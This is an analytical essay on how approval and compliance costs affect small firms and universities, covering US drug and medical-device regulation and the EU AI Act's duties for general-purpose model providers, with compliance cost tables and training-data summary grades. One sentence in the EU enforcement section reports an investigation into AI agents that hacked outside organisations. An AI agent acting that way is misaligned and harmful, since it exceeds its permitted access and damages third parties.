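According to IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025), companies that spend less than $200 million a year on research and have less than $500 million in revenue originated 43.5% of the new drugs launched worldwide in 2005–2009 and 65% of those launched in 2020–2024 (58% excluding drugs launched only in China). Smaller companies do at least as well with the most original drugs. According to *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022*, small and medium-sized companies created 49% of the drugs that worked in a new way and that the FDA approved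 in 2011–2014, and 62% of those it approved in 2019–2022.

The number of new drugs each year has also recovered. Companies introduced about 47 a year in 1957–61 and 15 a year in 1967–71, and RAPS reports that the FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025. The comparison is rough because the older counts leave out biological products such as vaccines. The industry also now spends far more on research to get a similar number.

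Small companies' share of new drugs shrinks between discovery and sale. They filed the application for 126 of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States in 2020–2024, or 46%. This isn't directly comparable with the worldwide figure of 65%, but it fits the usual account that many small companies sell or license promising drugs before development ends. The share also varies a lot from year to year. Evaluate's *Biotech Sponsors Dominate 2024 FDA Approvals* attributes almost two thirds of approvals in 2024 to biotechnology companies, but fewer than half in 2023.

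Even a small company that reaches the market often doesn't stay independent. The IQVIA Institute followed 176 such companies that had launched new drugs in the United States over ten years. Of these, 69 were still operating and still had their drug, larger companies had bought 58, and 21 had licensed their drug to a larger company. The acquisitions were worth more than $171 billion.

The cost of each stage helps explain this pattern. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, taking one compound to the end of phase 2 costs about $40 million, and only about one compound in seven reaches phase 3. Phase 3 costs more than twice as much as everything before it, but a drug that reaches it has a 58% chance of approval. Small companies can therefore make many cheap, risky bets, while a large company with cash and experienced trial staff pays for phase 3. The IQVIA Institute found that small companies fail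 more often than large ones but are still more productive, because their trials are simpler and faster. Frontier AI development would be harder to divide this way, because training the model is the expensive part and comes before most of the testing.

The government helps small companies with fees, but this makes little difference to their total costs. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that includes clinical data in fiscal year 2027. A company with fewer than 500 employees can have the fee waived on its first application. The waiver helps a company with no sales, but the fee is only about a twentieth of the cost of phase 3.

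Small companies mainly need investors, who can be hard to find. In 2025, biotechnology companies raised only $3 billion in initial public offerings, the lowest amount in ten years. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025* also reports that later share sales and similar financing fell from $46 billion to $30 billion, though this was still one of the better years of the decade. A company that can't raise enough for phase 3 has to find a partner, sell or stop.

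This is consistent with Thomas, because the small companies that lost out after 1962 mostly had to develop and market drugs themselves, while many of today's were founded after 1990 with the aim of selling the rights to a drug or the whole company. Biotechnology and venture capital probably did more to create them than any change in regulation. We can't tell how many more small companies there would be, or how many would have stayed independent, if approval were cheaper. A company at the IQVIA Institute's $200 million limit for a small company still spends more than 30 times as much on research as the computing researchers at the median university in Allen and Taufer's lower-funded states.

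Universities are still important at the discovery stage. *Role of global public sector research in discovering new drugs and vaccines* counts 364 FDA-approved drugs that universities and other public research institutions discovered at least in part. *Provenance and Clinical Benefit of Medicines Introduced to the French Market* covers 632 medicines that reached that market between 2008 and 2018, most of which were also authorised in the United States. Of these, 17.7% came from academic institutions, 10.9% from collaborations, 16.0% from biotechnology companies and 55.4% from the pharmaceutical industry.

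Academics more often supply the underlying science than the drug itself. *Public research funding and pharmaceutical prices* cites a study of 26 of the most important drugs and drug classes of recent decades. Public funding supported basic research behind 19 of them and contributed to the discovery of 11, but public researchers could claim sole credit for only four. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* estimates that the NIH spent an average of $1.44 billion on each drug that was the first to act on a new biological target, mostly on research done well before any application to the FDA. Approval rules hardly affect this work, because they start to apply when someone wants to give a compound to people. At that point, a university can license its discovery to a company, which then bears the compliance cost.

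### Approval as a source of trust

Approval may also help small companies compete with well-known ones, a benefit that none of the cost estimates include. Patients and doctors can't easily tell whether a new drug works, which Grabowski gives as the standard economic argument for regulating drugs. Without a regulator, a cautious doctor might rely on the manufacturer's reputation, which would favour companies that doctors already know. An approved drug from an unknown company has passed the same test as one from a famous company, so the doctor has less reason to care who made it.

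The thalidomide disaster probably made proof of a drug's efficacy more valuable. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing in 1973 that doctors must have become less willing to prescribe new drugs after the disaster, whatever the FDA did. If so, some of the companies that struggled with the cost of proving efficacy would also have struggled to sell drugs without that proof.

The same reasoning applies to investors and buyers. A large company considering a small company's drug can look at trials designed to meet the FDA's standard instead of relying on the small company's claims about how well the drug works. This probably makes it easier to sell a drug halfway through development, which is how many small companies make their money.

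The argument is plausible, but the economic studies of the 1962 law didn't test it. There is some reason to doubt it, since 51 companies introduced new drugs in a five-year period before 1962 without having to prove that they worked. Those drugs did have to pass a safety review, so doctors weren't judging them entirely on their own. Peltzman's finding that few of the drugs were ineffective also implies that doctors or the companies were already fairly good at weeding out useless ones.

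Carpenter and colleagues found that FDA reviewers also take longer with companies they don't know. An unknown company may no longer need to win over thousands of doctors one at a time, but it still has to win over the FDA. This is probably a better position for a newcomer, because it has to persuade only one agency and has published requirements to work from, though it still has to pay for the trials first.

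## What happened when medical device rules were relaxed

The studies of US drug approval measure what happened after a law made it harder to sell a new product. Medical devices allow the opposite test, because since 1980 the FDA has moved many types of device into a lower risk class with lighter requirements. It left similar types where they were, so economists can compare the two groups.

### What each class requires

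Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976. The agency sorts them into thousands of narrow types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and puts each type in one of three classes.

| Class | Examples | What the maker must usually do | Average FDA-related cost | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors, hospital beds | Register its facility | n/a | 41% |
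| II (moderate risk) | Spinal fusion devices, daily-wear contact lenses | Show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (510(k) clearance) | $24 million | 56% |
| III (high risk, or risk unknown) | Pacemakers, extended-wear contact lenses | Get premarket approval, with clinical evidence | $75 million | 2% |

The costs come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), a survey of 204 mostly young companies. These costs make up most of the total cost of getting a product from concept to market, which MedCity News reports as $31 million for Class II and $94 million for Class III. Trade associations for device makers and venture capital investors sponsored the survey and had an interest in high numbers. As with drugs, the figures also include some testing that companies would do anyway. Even if the figures are too high,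 a move from Class III to Class II clearly saves a company a lot of money, up to about $51 million per product on the survey's averages.

### Who entered after the rules changed

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined reclassifications between 1980 and 2015. Its main analysis covers 12 device types that moved from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II. It leaves out moves that companies had petitioned for, because a company might ask for lighter rules just when it has a product ready. Rogers compared the 12 types with types that had similar numbers of patents and FDA submissions beforehand, with types that the FDA reclassified only later, and with types that treat similar conditions. For example, the FDA moved daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II but kept extended-wear lenses in Class III. Before the changes, the reclassified and comparison types had followed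 similar trends.

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and device submissions rose by 140% to 315% relative to the comparison types. The number of firms making their first submission to the FDA rose by 600%. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were tiny. The table gives Rogers's preferred estimates per device type per year, with the percentages calculated from them.

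| | Before | Increase | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices submitted | 0.95 | 3.00 | 316% |
| New firms entering | 0.07 | 0.42 | 600% |
| Established firms entering | 0.28 | 1.38 | 493% |

A typical device type attracted one completely new firm every 14 years before the change and about one every two years afterwards. Entry by established firms, meaning those that had already submitted another type of device, rose by a smaller percentage, but they added more than three times as many entrants as new firms did. Lighter rules therefore brought in many more new firms but raised their share of entrants only slightly, from 20% to about 23%.

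Matthew Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* discusses an earlier version of the study, in which the flow of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. New entrants accounted for roughly 30% of the increase, or about 0.7 devices a year, and firms that had submitted to the FDA before accounted for the other 1.6. Someone could cite the 600% figure to argue that approval costs had kept small companies out and, without contradiction, cite the 1.6 to argue that established companies would gain most from deregulation. Established companies aren't necessarily large, since a firm with a single earlier submission counts as established.

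The effect seems to depend heavily on a firm's experience with the FDA. Among firms that had made submissions before, the least experienced quarter submitted about 850% more devices after a move to Class II, and the most experienced quarter about 50% more. When Rogers sorted companies by assets instead, the smallest third had the largest increase in patents. But asset figures were available only for publicly traded companies, so even the smallest third were much bigger than a typical start-up, and the analysis doesn't cover university laboratories.

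Newcomers' role looks bigger in patents than in submissions. After reclassification, the number of new firms filing patents each year rose by about 6.4 per device type, while the number of established firms doing so rose by 0.6, which wasn't statistically significant. New firms may have done much of the inventing while established firms brought more of the products to market, as with drugs, though many patents never lead to a product.

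Rogers checked whether new firms in the data were subsidiaries set up by large companies. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants that submitted devices after the FDA relaxed the rules for that type, only one was a subsidiary. Larger companies bought only two of the 20 over the next 13 years, whereas they bought a third of the small drug companies that the IQVIA Institute followed.

Twelve device types is a small sample, and Rogers's revisions to the study have changed the size of the estimated effects but not their direction. An early version, summarised in ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), reported up to 400% more patents and submissions and 1,000% more new manufacturers. The study counts firms that entered but doesn't measure their sales, so it can't show whether the leading manufacturers lost market share.

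Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on entry. Most happened in 1996 and 1998, when the FDA stopped requiring clearance for lower-risk items such as ventilator tubing so that its reviewers could concentrate on riskier ones. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, while entry by established firms didn't change significantly. Patents are the only measure of entry here because firms generally don't have to submit Class I devices for clearance.

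Prices of medical procedures that used these devices fell by about 27%, according to Rogers, who reports the fall as 32% because the estimate is in logarithms. The estimate covers only the 15 device types that Rogers could link to an outpatient procedure. It shrinks by more than half when human coders make the links instead of a language model, but both estimates suggest that competition increased. Procedure prices didn't change noticeably after devices moved from Class III to Class II.

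### What happened to safety

Serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospitalisations, did not rise significantly overall after device types moved from Class III to Class II. But in Rogers's preferred comparison, reports of hospitalisation rose by about three a year per device type, a statistically significant increase from a base of 0.25. The other two comparisons showed increases of similar size that were not statistically significant. More devices in use would produce more reports even if each device was as safe as before. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to medical procedures, too few to adjust for use, so we don't know whether the risk to each patient changed.

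After devices moved from Class II to Class I, serious events fell relative to the comparison devices. Rogers puts the reduction in hospitalisations at 61% to 71%. But in the preferred comparison, the estimated fall is 1.77 reports a year from a starting average of only 0.14. A count can't fall below zero, so most of the difference must come from a rise in reports about the comparison devices.

Fiedler identified a likely reason to be cautious about this. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database only in 1996, around the time of many of these reclassifications, so earlier counts may be a poor guide to how the two groups would have compared under fuller reporting. The 2025 version of the study includes several checks that address this. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, and so did events per procedure for the devices that Rogers could link to insurance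 claims. Product recalls were eventually about half as common as they would otherwise have been, though that difference appeared only about seven years after the change. It seems fairly likely that safety didn't get worse, but less certain that it improved as much as the main estimates imply.

### Why lighter review might help newcomers

Rogers's explanation for the entry of small firms is delay and the cost of financing it. Suppose a device would earn a profit of π a year, and each year's profit is worth a fraction δ of the previous year's because of risk, obsolescence and the cost of capital. If approval takes t years, the expected profits are worth

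π × δᵗ / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.8, a number invented for convenience, the device is worth 5 years' profit with no delay, 4 with a one-year delay and 3.2 with a two-year delay. In Rogers's model an experienced firm waits less than a newcomer, partly because regulators are quicker with firms they know, as they were with large drug companies. If the experienced firm waits one year and the newcomer two, abolishing the delay is worth 1 year's profit to the experienced firm and 1.8 years' profit to the newcomer.

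A shorter wait also saves the newcomer more on staff and trials than it saves an established company. Respondents to Makower and colleagues' survey estimated that delay costs about $1.3 million a month for a Class III device. A small company usually has to raise that money from investors, who want a return on it, while a large one can pay from its own funds.

Adverse events fell even though less review would normally mean more risk. Rogers argues that the threat of lawsuits replaced FDA review in deterring companies from selling unsafe devices. During the 1990s, a company whose Class II device injured someone could often defend itself in court by pointing to its FDA clearance. Makers of Class I devices had no clearance, so they lacked this defense. When the FDA moved a device to Class I, its maker saved the cost of review but faced greater liability if the device injured someone.

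But a company can't pay out more than it has. If a lawsuit would bankrupt a small firm, making the device a little safer does less to reduce the firm's expected losses. Lawyers and economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". The safety improvements were indeed concentrated among larger companies. The reform made it easier for small firms to enter the market but gave them less reason than large firms to be careful.

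In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Most of them already had little protection from lawsuits, so the move added little liability. Adverse events and recalls didn't change significantly. The move drew about five new firms a year into each device type over the next two years, compared with about one after the changes of the 1990s. These results fit the idea that liability improves safety, and suggest that it also deters entry.

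The liability explanation is plausible and has some support, but the timing in the 1990s complicates it. In 1996, the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the legal protection for Class II devices in general, so by 1998 a company whose device moved to Class I may not have had much protection left to lose.

Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance. An insurer would charge more for a dangerous product or insist on precautions, which would give the firm a reason to be careful even if it had few assets. But insurance is a compliance cost too, as Italian hospitals running academic drug trials found in 2009. Whether such a rule would preserve the gains for small firms would depend on what insurers charged.

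### Why the results apply to established devices

All the devices in the study had been in use for some time. The FDA chose which ones to reclassify because experience suggested that they were less risky than others in their class, and it puts new kinds of device in Class III by default. The estimates therefore describe what happens when a regulator relaxes requirements that experience has shown to be stricter than necessary, not what would have happened if it had never imposed them. Fiedler similarly points out that devices moved out of Class III look very different from the ones still in it.

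Rogers does find that the effect of reclassification on safety depends on the age of the device type. When a device is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, so testing before sale reveals a lot. Once doctors and engineers have seen the failures, the FDA can write standards that prevent them, and a full trial of each new version adds less. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II reduces safety if the type is younger than about 30 years and improves it if the type is older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. The 30-year figure is based on only 25 device types, so it is precise enough to suggest decades rather than years, but not an exact age. Over 80% of current Class III types are more than 30 years old.

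Regulators can take years to relax a rule even when the evidence to support the change exists. The FDA took about ten years to announce the reclassification of daily-wear contact lenses, largely because the data it needed were in manufacturers' confidential applications. These manufacturers had already paid for Class III approval, and their data would let competitors avoid it.

An expensive requirement can be worth having even if it keeps small firms out, so the entry of new firms doesn't show that Class III testing is too strict in general. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated how much device testing would produce the greatest total benefit to buyers and sellers. They couldn't distinguish US policy from that optimum, and found that the European Union, which had more lenient rules, could benefit from more testing.

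Frontier AI models are more like new devices than like hospital beds, because developers replace them within months and nobody has decades of experience with how a given model fails. Research on what happens to the first company to seek approval for a new device may therefore be more relevant to AI.

### The cost of being first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first high-risk device of each type with the next one submitted after the first was approved. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review. Stern estimates that this delay alone costs the company about 7% of what it spends on bringing the device to market.

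Being first is a slight advantage for drugs. An earlier version of the research, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 693 drugs and 847 devices. Each successive drug for the same group of diseases took about 2% longer to approve than the one before, perhaps because the FDA is more eager to approve the first treatment for a disease than the sixth. For devices, nearly all the extra delay fell on the first applicant.

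Across eight groups of heart devices, Stern found that being the first of a new official type added more than five months to FDA approval, even after accounting for whether the underlying technology was new. The novelty of the technology itself had no significant effect, which suggests that the delay did not come from reviewers needing time to understand it. Stern could separate the two effects because the FDA sometimes creates a new type for a modified version of a familiar device. By 1997, for example, it had been approving implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, for more than a decade, but it gave some new designs their own type.

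Unclear requirements seem to be a better explanation. A drug company knows that it will normally need three phases of clinical trials. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, so the law accepts many kinds of evidence and leaves a lot to the FDA's judgement. The first company to apply has to guess what evidence will be enough, and the FDA usually asks for more at least twice. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, thought it was close to approval in 2002. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. A competitor that applies later can see what the FDA accepted and avoid some of the first company's mistakes.

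The FDA can reduce this uncertainty by publishing the criteria it will use. For stents that release a drug to keep an artery open, it did so only in 2008, after companies had submitted five products and it had approved four. Stern studied nine types of heart device with such guidance and found that applications submitted after it was published were approved about six months sooner than those for similar devices without guidance, a reduction of roughly 40%. Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance, and reviewers may also have become faster with practice, so the figure is uncertain. But the size of the effect suggests that a regulator can save companies a lot of time without lowering its standards.

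Small companies have the most to gain from clear requirements, because they are least able to pay for an unexpected trial. Among makers of heart devices, financially constrained firms (private companies with annual revenues of no more than $500 million and no large parent) made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of the firms that followed, depending on the exact definition. The difference is weakly significant under two of the three definitions and not significant under the third. The data also leave out companies that gave up before approval, which could include small pioneers that ran out of money.

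Writing the criteria earlier would help pioneers most, but it is hard to do well. The FDA learns what to ask for partly from the first few applications, and a standard written too soon might require the wrong tests. Stern suggests that the agency and companies work out evaluation standards together during development, before anyone applies. The first company would then at least have the argument about evidence while its trial is still cheap to change.

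## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice describes how to meet them. These developers therefore have less to guess than the first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device, which has to guess what evidence the regulator will accept. They also don't have to wait for approval as drug and device companies do, because nobody needs permission to release a general-purpose model.

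### Who must do what

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning products and services such as software that ranks job applicants. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations by a computer.

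Much academic work falls below this threshold. Training a billion-parameter model on four GPUs, as Khandelwal and colleagues described, probably takes no more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

The Act calls whoever is responsible for a model its provider. Providers' duties depend on the type of model.

| Type of model | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation for the regulator; give information to companies that build on the model; have a policy for obeying copyright law; publish a summary of the training data; appoint a representative if based outside the EU |
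| Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Have the copyright policy and publish the training data summary |
| Model with systemic risk, open or not | Everything in the first row; test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from theft and intrusion |

The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that threshold. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but the extra duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

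Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and includes provisions on outside evaluators. The transparency chapter includes a template for documenting a model, which should save small providers some legal fees. The code is voluntary, but providers of systemic-risk models who don't follow it must explain why their own methods are adequate.

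These duties began in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't penalise anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and take a model off the market, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The limit is the higher of the two, so any organisation with a turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million ceiling. Fines have to be proportionate, but the ceiling is highest relative to income for small developers.

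The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In the best-known case, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

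### When a university becomes a provider

A provider develops a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A university that trains a model, experiments on it and publishes a paper is therefore not a provider. Neither is one that buys its staff access to a company's chatbot.

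The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exclusion covers most academic work with models, including most safety research. A university loses it by releasing a general-purpose model for companies and the public to build on, and probably becomes a provider even if it earns nothing.

Many releases fall between these cases. Suppose a research group posts a large model online so that other scientists can check its results, under a standard open-source licence that also allows commercial use. The licence makes it harder to argue that research is the model's sole purpose, and it isn't clear whether the release is a commercial activity. A cautious university might pay for legal advice or restrict the licence to research. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) propose amending the research exemptions, among other parts of the Act, in *"Simplifying" European AI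 Regulation*.

Keeping a model in-house doesn't always exempt its developer from the rules. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights. A university that used its own large model to help decide which applicants to admit could therefore become a provider, and would also have to consider the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

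A university that becomes a provider can still use the open-source exemption. To qualify, it must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights (the trained parameters) and details of the architecture. The exemption removes three of the five basic duties. The copyright policy and the training data summary are still required, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data it was trained on.

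The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so an exempt model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP becomes subject to the three basic duties as well as the new ones. Few universities are close to that scale now. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more public projects each year unless the Commission raises it, which it must do when technical progress makes this necessary.

Most academics adapt existing models instead of training their own, which is unlikely to make them providers. The Commission counts someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guideline, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.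 Four H100 GPUs working at 40% of their top speed would need about eight months to reach the lower limit. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four GPUs for days at a time.

Small firms get some further help, mostly for makers of high-risk systems. They can use simpler documentation and quality management, and they get free access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision. In 2025 the Commission proposed extending some of these benefits to another 8,250 slightly larger companies. A university with thousands of employees is too big to count as a small firm, so it relies mainly on the exemptions for research and open-source models.

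### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text for general-purpose models then under discussion. The think tank did this work in December 2023, while the Parliament and EU governments were still negotiating the Act. Article 28b never became law, so the estimate is now mainly useful for showing how such costs change with size.

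The Future Society counted three compliance costs per model. The first is a team of five people, on San Francisco salaries, who test the model for three months or longer. The second is testing by outsiders, including the chance of failing and having to repeat it. The third is technical documentation and a quality management system, the set of written procedures a company uses to check its own work. The totals below are sums of The Future Society's figures.

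| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €823,662 | €60.7 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €483,333 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €981,281 | €234.5 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,243 | €1,992.5 million | 0.07% |

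From the top row to the bottom, computing rises 100-fold and investment about 33-fold, but the cost of compliance rises only 1.7-fold. Relative to investment, compliance therefore costs about 19 times as much for the smaller model. Most of the cost behaves like the fixed term F in the formula (F + v × n) / B.

The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter binding rules than the negotiators were considering, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP. It still campaigns for strict enforcement of the Act. But it deliberately assumed high compliance costs. It assumed a 90% chance that a developer at 10²⁶ FLOP would need a second outside evaluation, and it used salaries two to three times European levels.

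Its estimates of investment are also high, which makes the percentages look small. They are based on a developer buying its chips instead of renting them. They also include €41.4 million a year for staff regardless of the model's size, a figure based on half of OpenAI's wage bill. These assumptions are reasonable for a frontier company, but a university would spend far less on the same model.

A university project with a budget of €2 million could train a model using 10²⁴ FLOP. This would take about 700,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. At an assumed rent of €2 an hour, the computing would cost €1.4 million, leaving €600,000 for everything else. Compliance at €823,662 would take 41% of the whole budget, so the project could pay for it only by training a smaller model. If the internal testers were paid European salaries, compliance would still take about 30%.

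Under the final law, the same project would face hardly any of these costs. A model of this size is well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the tests aren't compulsory. About €330,000 of the documentation figure is for a quality management system, which only high-risk systems need. The remaining €30,000 or so, 1.5% of the budget, is for technical documentation, and the open-source exemption would remove this too. The project would still have to pay for the copyright policy and the training data summary, neither of which The Future Society priced.

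A public project that passed the threshold would be much worse off than a company. Renting enough H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP on the same terms would cost about €14 million. The Future Society's compliance estimate of €981,281 would be 7% of that, compared with the 0.42% it calculated for a company. The estimate also omits cybersecurity, which could be a large fixed cost for a university that has never had to protect a model from theft.

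Newer evidence comes mostly from interviews. In autumn 2025 Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations, and a workshop with 15 participants. The themes they identified included high compliance costs, a disproportionate burden on small and medium-sized firms, and compliance as a competitive advantage. Some participants described companies avoiding high-risk products. The German AI Association supported the study, which covers the whole Act. Interviews like these can show what companies worry about but not how much they spend.

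### The dispute over 17%

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much larger estimate, writing that the proposed Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It took the 17% from a study that the research institute CEPS and two partners did for the Commission.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the Center for Data Innovation had misused the cost estimate. The estimate applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of AI systems. It also applied in full only to companies with none of the required practices in place, and most companies already have some, such as checking that their products are accurate. Taking 10% of the Center's figures gives about 1.7% of AI spending and €3 billion, and accounting for what companies already do would reduce both.

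CEPS was defending its own study, but it is clearly right about what the number measured. CEPS also accepted that the costs could be serious for a small company. Setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. The Future Society later used the upper figure. A start-up with a budget of €2 million would spend up to 16.5% of that on setup, though it could reuse the system for its next product.

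The 17% estimate is for the EU's high-risk rules, not its rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, such as grading exams or choosing whom to hire, and they require different documents and checks. If a university releases a language model for general use and a company turns it into an exam grader, the company has to meet the high-risk rules but the university doesn't. No one can compare the 17% with real costs yet, because the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate.

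### What Apertus did to comply

Public institutions in Switzerland designed the Apertus model to meet the AI Act's data requirements, even though the country is outside the EU. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues describe training the model on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) using up to 4,096 GPUs. A standard rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger version. Apertus is therefore a general-purpose model but below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and it can use the open-source exemption. The Commission counts all later training by the same provider as part of the same model, so a developer that kept training a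 model like this could pass the threshold after about 60% more computing.

Most of the compliance work was on the training data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked these files in January 2025 for up to two million of the largest sites in their data, and removed every page from sites that had opted out, including copies dating back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, removed code and other data that lacked a suitable licence, and used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat its sources word for word.

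The Swiss AI Initiative's model page, *Apertus 70B 2509*, links to documents for the AI Act and the code of practice and gives an address for people who want their data removed. The developers plan to offer a filter that blocks such data from the model's output. Some of this work goes beyond the AI Act. EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, lists Swiss data protection and copyright law among the requirements, and the developers also filtered out toxic text in nine languages.

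About 100 people worked on or advised the project. Two advisers from the law firm Vischer wrote a legal assessment of training language models under Swiss law. Legal help like this would be expensive for a small research group but is a minor cost for a project with a national supercomputer.

Filtering out some of the data didn't obviously hurt the model. The larger Apertus averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both about a year older. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the filtering. One of the developers says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that they weren't trying to match the leading companies.

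Apertus is evidence that two rich universities can comply, but weaker evidence that a group with €2 million could. However, its developers published their filtering tools and the scripts for rebuilding their training data. Another university can reuse these and model its own documents on those for Apertus, so the second public project to comply should pay less than the first.

### Who has published a training data summary

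The training data summary is the easiest requirement for outsiders to check because it has to be public. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for grading the summaries on transparency and usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a running list of grades.

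In early 2026 only four providers had published a summary, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. The companies with the most lawyers were not among them. Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by early August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and 80 by early December. These are some of the December grades from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

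| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs | PLLuM-12B | B+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |

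Large companies could most easily absorb a fixed cost, but they do worse on the summary because most of its cost to them comes from what it would reveal. A company may be facing lawsuits over its training data, or may not want rivals to know where the data came from. Apertus's developers had already published their sources, so they only had to fill in the form. Their first summary for a later version, Apertus 1.5, got a C and a C+ because it left out details of the web crawlers they had used (AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5*, 2026). By December the grades had risen to B+ and A+.

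The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and the AI Office might accept summaries that the lab marks down. The lab also listed 46 models that it thought should have a summary but for which it couldn't find one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made many of them, but the list also includes models from smaller companies such as Almawave and Writer. A list of released models would miss any that a university withheld because of the Act. Still, public and non-profit developers in at least three countries have published both models and summaries under these rules, so this duty hasn't stopped them from releasing models.

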